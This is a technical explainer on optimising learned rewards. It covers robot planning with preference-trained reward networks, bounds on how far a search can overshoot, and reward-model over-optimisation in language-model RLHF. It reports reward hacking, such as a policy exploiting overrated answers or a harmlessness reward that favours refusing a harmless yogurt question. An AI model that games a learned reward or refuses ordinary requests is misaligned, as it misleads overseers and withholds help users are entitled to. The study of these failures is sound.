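Two of the tasks use simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which earn reward mainly for moving forward. For each walker, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips. Their answers agreed with the simulator's own reward on 73% of the cheetah pairs and 64% of the hopper pairs.

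The other tasks come from Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The Bradley–Terry model generated most of these labels, with enough randomness to get 12–14% of the pairs wrong. The two authors also labelled some pairs themselves without seeing the true returns. One of them judged 300 pairs of drawer clips, could not decide on 55, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

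For each set of labels, Bakshi and Bose trained five small networks that assign a reward to every step. They ran the planner with each network from two starting states, once in most settings and twice in the main ones. The table gives the average true return per episode and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets. "Gentle" means a temperature of 3 and "hard" a temperature of 0.01.

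| Controller | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Plain average of the noisy plans | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
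| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

On the cheetah, searching harder with the learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, the same change raised it from 884 to 980, so searching harder is worthwhile if the reward is good enough. However, the true return is the simulator's measure. The crowd workers may have cared about something else, such as a natural gait, and nobody asked them to judge the final behaviour.

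The hopper's return dropped from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. At temperatures of 1 and below, it fell over before the end of most episodes. A 20-step plan can score well and end just before a fall, and this planner has no terminal cost or terminal set to penalise or rule out such a plan. The one-dimensional controller with r = 3 failed for a similar reason, although it minimised exactly the right cost. The hopper is weak evidence against learned rewards, since its return dropped by 112 with the learned reward and by 179 with the true one.

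The clearest failure is the drawer task with a reward learned from human labels. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20. Adding the other author's labels, which brought the total to 500, did not help.

Increasing the number of synthetic labels from 500 to 2,000 stopped harder search from hurting the drawer task, but not the plate task. With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the drawer's return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate's from 977 to 319. On the window task, hard search helped with every number of labels, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. The number of labels needed to make search safe therefore depends on the task and cannot be inferred from the drawer experiment alone.

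### Why accurate labels were not enough

The network trained on the 300 human drawer labels ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly, more than any other network in the study, but it produced the worst controller. The three-block experiments had already shown a much smaller mismatch between label accuracy and control quality for quadratic costs.

The 55 undecided pairs seem to be responsible. Bakshi and Bose retrained the network on different versions of the same 300 pairs:

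- With every pair ordered by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 random pairs removed, it also opened the drawer in 6 of 10.
- With the 55 undecided pairs removed and the others in true order, it never did.

A planner compares 256 slightly different versions of one plan, so it depends on the fine distinctions that people are least able to judge. The usual accuracy figure leaves out the pairs that people gave up on. In recorded runs with human labels, the arm made a pulling movement about 10 centimetres short of the handle, which could look very much like opening a drawer to someone watching a small clip.

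This complicates the advice on choosing comparisons. The pool-based strategy of El Hasnaouy and colleagues selects pairs that differ from those already labelled and whose winner the current cost cannot predict. Some of these may be the close calls that the drawer planner needed, but a person may be unable to tell which option is better.

Testing the network on the planner's own proposals is a better check. For the drawer with 500 synthetic labels, the network ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but the correlation between learned and true returns over the 256 proposals was 0.07. The hopper's network had a correlation of 0.08 per step on its labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. In eleven of thirteen settings, the correlation on the proposals also predicted, to within 6%, how the true return would change as the planner began to search.

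Bakshi and Bose suggest, without claiming to have proven the mechanism, that search went wrong in two ways. With synthetic drawer labels, the learned return of the executed episode rose as the true return fell. The arm had moved to a corner of the workspace that was absent from the data, and the network assigned that corner a high reward. On the plate task, and with human labels, the learned return of the executed episode also fell. There the planner seems to have picked plans that scored well at one step but were dropped when it replanned at the next. This can happen only in a closed loop, where the robot never carries out a whole plan.

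A reward can also overrate a whole type of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against frozen visual rewards instead of planning with them. Compared with a reward for actual progress on the task, one of these rewards increased failures in which the robot handled the wrong object by 5.3 percentage points.

### How much a search can lose

At a given state, let Jᵢ be the true return of plan i and Ĵᵢ its learned return, both on the same scale. The error is eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. Without any search, all N plans have the same weight, 1/N. A search changes the weight of plan i to wᵢ/N, where the wᵢ average 1. The predicted gain is the weighted average of Ĵ minus its plain average, and the true gain is the same difference for J. Subtracting one from the other gives

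predicted gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ.

Because the numbers wᵢ − 1 average zero, an error that is the same for all plans cancels out. Only the spread of the errors matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · s,

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors over the N plans and

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²).

The number s measures how far the search has moved from the original proposals. It is zero if all plans keep the same weight. If the planner averages only the best k of the N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

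If the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus 0.5s.

| Plans averaged | Predicted gain | Distance s | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
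| Best 32 | 1.64 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 1.94 | about 0 |
| The single best | 2.83 | 15.97 | 7.98 | −5.2 |

A simple case explains why the last row looks so pessimistic. Suppose the network rates 255 plans almost perfectly and overrates one by 8. The standard deviation of the errors is still only 0.5, but the overrated plan gets the top score, so a planner that takes only the highest-scoring plan will choose it. Averaging 64 plans reduces the same error to an eighth of a point.

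Errors are often less harmful than this. If they were normally distributed and unrelated to the true return, the single best plan would gain 2.1 on average and the best 64 only 0.95. Whether hard search helps therefore depends on whether the network makes a few large errors on plans the planner can find, which an average error cannot show.

Taking more samples makes the worst case worse. With 1,024 plans instead of 256, the best score rises only from 2.8 to about 3.2, while the largest possible shortfall doubles to 16. This is consistent with the theory of MPPI. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, prove that, given enough samples, lowering the temperature brings the plan arbitrarily close to the optimum of the cost that the planner was given. If that cost is wrong, the planner will get close to the wrong plan.

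The inequality is about the average return of the weighted plans, but MPPI applies the average of those plans, which is a new plan. Averaging made little difference in the experiments, lowering the return by at most 0.05 standard deviations except on the window task, where the drop was 0.15.

### A temperature that matches the error

Averaging the best 64 plans is not quite the best choice in the example. Bakshi and Bose prove that the largest guaranteed gain comes from weights of the form

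wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ),

at the temperature for which λs = σₑ. The number c is a cut-off, chosen so that the weights average 1. This way of weighting plans comes from an earlier variant of MPPI by Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*. In the example the cut-off is 0.24 and the temperature 0.29. About 60% of the plans get no weight, and the others count in proportion to how far they exceed the cut-off. The distance s is then 1.73, and the guaranteed gain rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

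If the errors spread at least as widely as the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the rule leaves all the weights equal.

The planner can compute λ and s from its own weights, but it has to estimate σₑ separately. Using the disagreement between the five networks as the estimate understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

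Bakshi and Bose estimate it from comparisons instead. Somebody ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the network orders a share c of them the same way (this c is unrelated to the cut-off), its correlation with the true return is estimated as

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

a formula that is exact for normally distributed returns. The error spread is then √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. The error of 0.5 in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, or agreement on 83 of the 100 pairs. With agreement on 60 pairs the correlation is 0.31, the error spread is 95% of the score spread, and the planner barely searches. At 50 or fewer it does not search at all.

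A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation. Sixty agreements have a standard error of about five, and one standard error either way puts the correlation between 0.16 and 0.45. The rule also uses the same estimate for every state, although the network may be much worse in some states than in others.

When the researchers gave the rule the exact error spread at each of 2,042 states, its return never fell below that of the unsearched proposals, as the theorem requires. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans 150 times per episode has many chances to reach such a state.

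With the correlation estimated from 100 pairs ranked by true return, the full controller did as follows. The other rows are alternative fixes.

| Controller with learned reward | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Automatic temperature, no calibration | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
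| Five networks, mean score minus one standard deviation, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Five networks, mean score, cut-off weights, hard search | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |

The calibrated controller never failed on the arm. But on the drawer and the plate it did slightly worse than the plain average of the noisy plans, and in every column except the hopper's it did worse than the cloned policy alone. With human labels, the calibration set the planner to do no search at all. The rule is mainly useful for detecting when a learned reward is not worth optimising, and in that case a developer could simply run the cloned policy. On the window task, where search was safe, the rule's conservative setting reduced return.

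The theorem also covers only part of what happens in a closed loop. The episode return depends on the gain from choosing among plans, the loss from the added noise, the effect of averaging, and what happens after each 20-step plan ends. On the drawer task, choosing among plans gained 632 points per episode with the true reward but lost 373 with the human labels. On the plate task, choosing among plans gained points even with the learned reward, and the losses came from what happened after the 20 planned steps.

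### When the judge shares the mistake

Most of these calibrations used the true return, which a real robot would not have. A person would have to rank the 100 pairs instead, and the calibration would depend on who that person is.

When the same author labeled the drawer network's training data and ranked the calibration pairs, the planner searched too much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked the pairs, the planner searched very little and opened the drawer every time.

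Someone who mistakes a pulling motion in front of the handle for progress will teach the network to reward it, and will later agree with the network's rankings of such movements because both contain the same error. Random mistakes in the calibration do less harm, since they lower the agreement and make the planner more cautious.

Ties made the problem worse because both authors called about 70% of the calibration pairs too close to decide, which left only the easy pairs. Correcting the estimate for the number of ties brought the first author's calibration to 10 successes in 10 runs. The correction only accounts for undecided pairs, so it would still miss a bias that the person holds confidently.

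### Labelling what the planner does

Subtracting the disagreement among the five networks from the score worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels and badly on the plate. This fits the two kinds of failure. The networks' scores differ in a corner of the workspace that none of them was trained on, so the penalty keeps the arm away from it. The penalty does not help if all five networks give the same bad plan a high score.

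The most effective fix was to collect different labels. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer network on 250 pairs, let the planner use it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the disagreement penalty raised the score to 975, with success in all ten runs. That is better than the cloned policy and about as good as the result with 2,000 labels from the original data.

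El Hasnaouy and colleagues' query-synthesis strategy uses the same idea, but in their tests it did no better than careful selection from old runs, possibly because their cost was quadratic, so a few matrices determined its values far from the data. A neural network can give an unfamiliar state almost any reward, so there is more to correct.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by steering the planner toward plans with uncertain outcomes. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, measured by disagreement among networks. The bonus covers uncertainty in the reward, the dynamics and a value function that estimates the reward after the horizon. The planner draws 512 plans of 7 or 11 steps, fits a normal distribution to the best 64, and repeats this six times before applying the first input.

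A plan that the learned reward overrates is useful in this setting because the robot carries it out, it can lose a comparison, and the next fit then corrects the reward. On ten Meta-World tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonuses or optimistic selection of pairs. The labels came from the true reward, with between 500 and 10,000 per task. Once the labels run out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

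Bakshi and Bose tried a similar optimistic planner with a fixed reward and no new labels. It opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never succeeded on the plate. Performance still collapsed without the optimism bonus, so optimism alone was not the cause. The planner was a strong optimiser, and it was the best one they tested when given the true reward.

Nabail and colleagues rewarded uncertainty during training. When they reversed the sign of this bonus to penalise uncertainty during testing, success on the drawer task fell from 77.7% to 30.8%, and on a coffee-machine task from 86.2% to 51.0%. They suspect that their uncertainty estimate guides exploration well but measures risk poorly.

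They also prove that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero as training continues, if the value function's errors do not grow too quickly. The proof assumes that the planner always finds the best plan and that the uncertainty estimates are valid bounds on the error. The underestimate by a factor of 2.8 shows that disagreement between networks can fall well short of such a bound. The proof also does not limit what the robot does during training, which matters more on a real arm than in a simulator.

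### The same effect with other scores and models

The results held when the planner used a model learned from recorded data instead of an exact simulator. Planning with the true reward still beat the cloned policy, while searching harder with the learned reward cut the cheetah's return from 377 to 255 and the return on the drawer task from 842 to 650. A network that scored camera images instead of states was just as accurate on held-out pairs, but when the planner searched hard against it, the arm opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

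Some robots use an even simpler search called best-of-N, in which a policy proposes N actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest learned score. With a score trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 noisy actions by score was clearly worse than taking one at random, with a return of 530 against 755 on the drawer task. With 2,000 pairs, choosing by score was better for every N.

All of this evidence is from simulation with small networks, and the human labels came from the two authors. Bakshi and Bose had submitted the paper for publication but not yet released their code. The drop from 20 successes to none on the drawer is too large to be chance, but it comes from one task and one set of clips.

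### State limits and stability

None of these experiments sets a limit on the state. MPPI can easily enforce input limits because it can clip every sampled input, and the average of permitted inputs is also permitted if the set of permitted inputs is convex. But averaging paths that each satisfy a state limit may produce one that violates it. If half of the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes into the obstacle. The racing car of Williams and colleagues stayed on its track because the cost function heavily penalized leaving it.

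*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured violations of safety limits. The robot chose among actions proposed by a large network that turns images and instructions into movements. A formula scored each action for safety and progress, using a simulator with deliberate errors, so the errors were in the predictions rather than the preferences.

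Over all 60 tasks, choosing among 75 candidate actions instead of taking one lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an exact simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. In some tasks, which the researchers selected because the effect was strong, having more candidates led to more violations. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from four of ten episodes to eight of ten as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50.

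A hard filter did not solve this. Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. At the same set of decisions, this method selected an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The heating controller avoids the problem by assuming a bound on the model's error and leaving a safety margin for the largest error within it. As long as the error stays within that bound, a more thorough search cannot lead to a violation.

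Stability proofs for MPPI need conditions that the walker and arm experiments do not meet. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) assumes that the stage and terminal costs meet conditions like those of the descent proof and that an exactly optimised MPC is already stable. Under these assumptions, MPPI keeps the state close to the target for a chosen length of time, with high probability, if it imitates that MPC well enough. Lei and colleagues need no terminal constraint, but they also need a stage cost that grows with the state. A network fitted to clips is not guaranteed to have this property, and a running cheetah has no resting state from which to measure the growth.

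Even if an engineer built these properties into the learned reward, the stability proof and the error bound would call for opposite temperature settings. The proof requires a low temperature and many samples, so that MPPI stays close to the optimal plan, while the best temperature under the error bound rises as the reward becomes less reliable. An engineer could avoid this conflict by imposing a separate decrease constraint, like the one used earlier with a neural cost, on the input that the planner finally chooses. This constraint keeps a system stable at any temperature if the engineer knows a suitable Lyapunov function and has an accurate model, both of which are hard to obtain for a hopping robot.

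## Language models: misspecified reward models compared with control

Developers of language models also optimise against rewards learned from comparisons, and researchers have measured over-optimisation there on a larger scale than in robotics. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one, so for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over whole answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts this distribution towards answers that people prefer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the usual procedure:

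1. Developers train the model to imitate good example answers. The result is the reference policy π_ref.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns a score r̂ for each answer by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximise the average of r̂ minus λ times the divergence of π from π_ref.

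The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two models are identical. If π always gives an answer that π_ref gives one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6. A large λ therefore keeps the model's answers close to those it would have given before.

Developers can also skip the third step and use best-of-N, as some robots do. This method samples N complete answers from the reference policy and picks the one that the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

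### What corresponds to what

If the optimisation in step 3 were exact, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/λ). The sampling planner MPPI weights its plans by the same exponential formula. MPPI then averages the plans, but a language model has to output one answer because texts can't be meaningfully averaged.

| In MPC | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Present state | The prompt and the text so far |
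| Input | The next token, or a whole answer |
| Dynamics | Append the token to the text |
| Learned cost | Reward model, with the sign reversed |
| Cloned policy that proposes plans | Reference policy |
| Temperature and number of sampled plans | Penalty weight λ, or N in best-of-N |
| New optimisation after every measurement | Usually none once training is over |
| Limits on states and inputs | Rarely a formula that a program can check |
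| Target, terminal set | None |

Language models appear to have an advantage in the row on dynamics. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies MPC to text and notes that the transition from one state to the next is known and deterministic. A frozen language model generates the proposals, and the method improves an answer by solving a series of smaller problems, with a reward for each part.

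But this exact model covers only the text. If the answer recommends a dose of medicine, the model predicts which words the reader will see but not what happens when the reader takes the dose. In a heating controller, by contrast, the predicted state includes the room temperature, which is what the occupants care about. For most uses of a language model, no trusted model of the consequences exists.

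The lack of explicit limits on a language model's answers matters just as much. A program can test whether a temperature lies between 20 and 24 °C, but nobody has a similar test for whether an answer is misleading or dangerous, so developers usually have to learn one from examples.

### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

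The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

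Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The peak was in almost the same place for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty didn't raise the peak. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

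Some later methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of m answers is then about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed

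σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

This ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%. By a separate argument, the gain is at most σ√(2K) if the KL divergence is at most K. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

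Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on 300 pairs of answers per prompt, increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%.

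The evidence therefore supports slow growth well, but not the exact law. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, whereas a reward model is useful because labels on some answers help predict the rewards of others. Aouad and colleagues selected from or reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training a language model.

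### Low training error with high regret

Regret is the true reward lost compared with a better policy. A reward model can have a tiny average error and still lead to large regret, as a made-up example shows. For some prompt, the reference policy gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
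| Bad, but overrated | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 0.001, and the label accuracy on random pairs with different true rewards is 98.9%. Best-of-N nevertheless gives the following averages.

| N | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1,024 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

A small search usually selects a good answer. With N = 1,024, the search includes at least one bad answer 64% of the time, and it then selects a bad one. The training error is an average over what the reference policy writes, but optimisation changes what the model writes.

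*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Let ε² be the mean squared error under the reference policy, and let w be the factor by which a new policy multiplies the probability of an answer. The average error under the new policy is at most √(C·ε²), where C is the average of w² over the reference policy's answers. A policy that always gives the bad answer has C = 1,000, so the bound is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which equals its actual error. C is 1 + s², where s is the planner bound's measure of how far the search has moved from the original proposals.

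They also prove that if a good policy has a large C, there are cases in which no method can guarantee a regret below about √(C·ε²)/4. Best-of-N's regret can be considerably larger, growing like √(N·ε²) in the worst case.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws one answer with probability proportional to the same cut-off weights that Bakshi and Bose's robot planner uses, with a parameter β in place of the temperature. These weights can raise a rare answer's probability much less than exponential weights can. In the example, the true reward at each method's best setting is 0.68 for exponential weights, 0.77 for best-of-N and 0.79 for the cut-off weights.

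On grade-school maths problems, a model's accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while its accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The developer must still choose β, and the best choice depends on ε, which is unknown.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result for the fitting step. In a problem with four actions, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward gives an average reward at least 0.1 below the optimum, for any number of comparisons above one. With a pessimistic method, which lowers the estimates for rarely compared actions, regret shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons.

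Label accuracy also doesn't measure how fast a policy can learn from a reward model, a weakness that hardly matters in MPC. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the training time grows as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. An MPC solver that finds the exact minimum picks the best plan however small its cost advantage, but reinforcement learning moves in small steps whose size depends on the differences in reward.

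*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. The language models performed significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. A benchmark score alone is therefore a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

### What more labels can cure

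The simplest cause of a wrong reward model is too few labels. More comparisons of the same kind reduce random error, but the measurements above suggest that the benefit grows slowly.

Correcting poor coverage requires labels on different answers. In the example, there is a 61% chance that 500 randomly chosen answers would include no bad one. Collecting comparisons among the winners of a best-of-1,024 search would reveal the problem almost immediately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such errors as dependent on the decision, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

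Developers can therefore collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If every round worked equally well, then under the formula of Gao and colleagues the best gain from k rounds would be k times the best gain from one. They expected this relationship to stop holding at some point, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later work in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought diminishing gains.

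A spurious feature is one that correlates with quality in the data without causing it. If longer answers are usually better in the labelled pairs, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model gave high scores to answers containing apologies, the language model learned to exploit this, and the training collapsed.

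*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a harmlessness reward that rewarded models for refusing to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model, not used in training, penalised the same refusals. More labels help correct this kind of error if they separate the rewarded feature from the quality of the answer, for example by comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. If a reward model favours length, more pairs in which the longer answer happens to be better would only strengthen the error.

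Collecting more labels does not correct a wrong model of how people choose. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model assigns one reward to each answer, so the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts that 50% of people hold each of these preferences, when 67% do. Adding more people with these three rankings in equal numbers would not change the fit. Fixing the error requires a model that allows people to differ, or a decision about whose preferences should count.

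Finally, labellers may be unable to see what matters. In the 2017 experiments on learning from film clips, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. People who judge a program by reading it may miss an error that only a test would reveal. More labels from the same view would make the reward model more confident in the same error. Labellers would need another camera angle, test results or more expertise. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and intentions as the main limitation of their study. Both they and Aouad and colleagues let a gold model define the true reward, so neither experiment measures this kind of misspecification.

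### A separate constraint

A single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness lets a very helpful answer make up for some harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two. A reward model r̂ learns from comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost model ĉ learns from comparisons of harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the resulting problem as

maximise the average of r̂ minus the KL penalty, subject to: average of ĉ ≤ τ.

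Because of this separation, a developer can make the model stricter by lowering τ without relabelling the data, and labellers don't have to decide how much harm a useful answer may contain.

Comparisons alone are not enough to set such a threshold, because they determine only differences in cost. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave all predicted preferences unchanged but could move every answer over the threshold. Safe RLHF therefore also asks people to label each answer as safe or unsafe. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. An answer with cost 2 then has a predicted 88% probability of being labelled unsafe.

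Even with a perfect cost model, this constraint is weaker than a limit in MPC because it applies to an average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a threshold of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the policy meets its constraint with high probability. The guarantee accounts for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of answers. But the experiments measured harmfulness with a trained cost model, so they provide little evidence about harm that the model does not detect.

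A learned constraint can be wrong for the same reasons as a learned reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that when two answers are both harmless, the Bradley–Terry fit still assigns a higher cost to the one people rank as less safe. In two examples, Safe RLHF's cost model marked safe answers as unsafe, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70. A classifier trained on direct labels instead of comparisons scored them 0.05 and 0.35. These are selected examples, and a classifier can also make mistakes.

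Errors in the opposite direction, where the cost model underrates harm, are more dangerous. The optimiser looks for answers with a high learned reward among those with an acceptable learned cost. If some harmful answers earn a high reward, the search favours those that the cost model underrates. The robot with a hard filter based on a faulty simulator failed this way, selecting more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew. A separate constraint is therefore most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the reward model. Training both models on labels for the same answers makes their errors more likely to be related.

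### Could control-style guarantees carry over?

The strongest argument in favour is that the proof of constraint satisfaction does not use the cost. It needs a sufficiently accurate model, limits that a program can check, and an input known to be safe. Some software tasks provide all three.

Suppose a language model manages a calendar through a program that carries out its commands. The program can predict exactly how each command changes the calendar and check the rule that nobody has two meetings at once. Doing nothing is always allowed. If the calendar satisfies the rule now and the program rejects every command that would break it, the rule will hold at every later step, however bad the reward model is. This is the safety filter argument, with "do nothing" as the safe controller.

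A limited performance guarantee is also possible. A developer can ask people to score answers from the reference policy, estimate ε from these scores and compute C from the two models' probabilities. The average error in the learned reward is then at most √(C·ε²). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers another guarantee for developers who know the largest possible angle between the learned and true rewards, treated as vectors. Its method stops the optimisation before any true reward within that angle can fall, but it may stop too early and miss further gains in true reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead combines several models, weighting them using a small number of answers with known true scores.

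The first objection is that a program can't check every rule. It can check that an e-mail goes to a permitted address, but not that the e-mail is honest. The second is that doing nothing is safe only if the situation doesn't get worse by itself. With zero input, the state of the unstable one-dimensional system keeps doubling until it exceeds its limit. Refusing to answer someone who describes a medical emergency may be just as unsafe.

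The heating controller also relies on a known bound on disturbances. A language model receives arbitrary text from users and documents, and nobody knows a comparable bound on how the people and systems around it will react. Allowing for every possible reaction could leave the model with no permitted answer, just as the one-dimensional system has no usable safe set once the disturbance can exceed 0.5.

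The performance bounds depend on errors that are hard to measure where they matter. If the 500 answers miss the overrated one, as they probably will, the estimate of ε will be 0, and the bound will imply perfect accuracy under any amount of optimisation. A more careful estimate would allow for unseen errors, but the resulting bound would usually be too loose to be useful for a policy that strongly favours rare answers.
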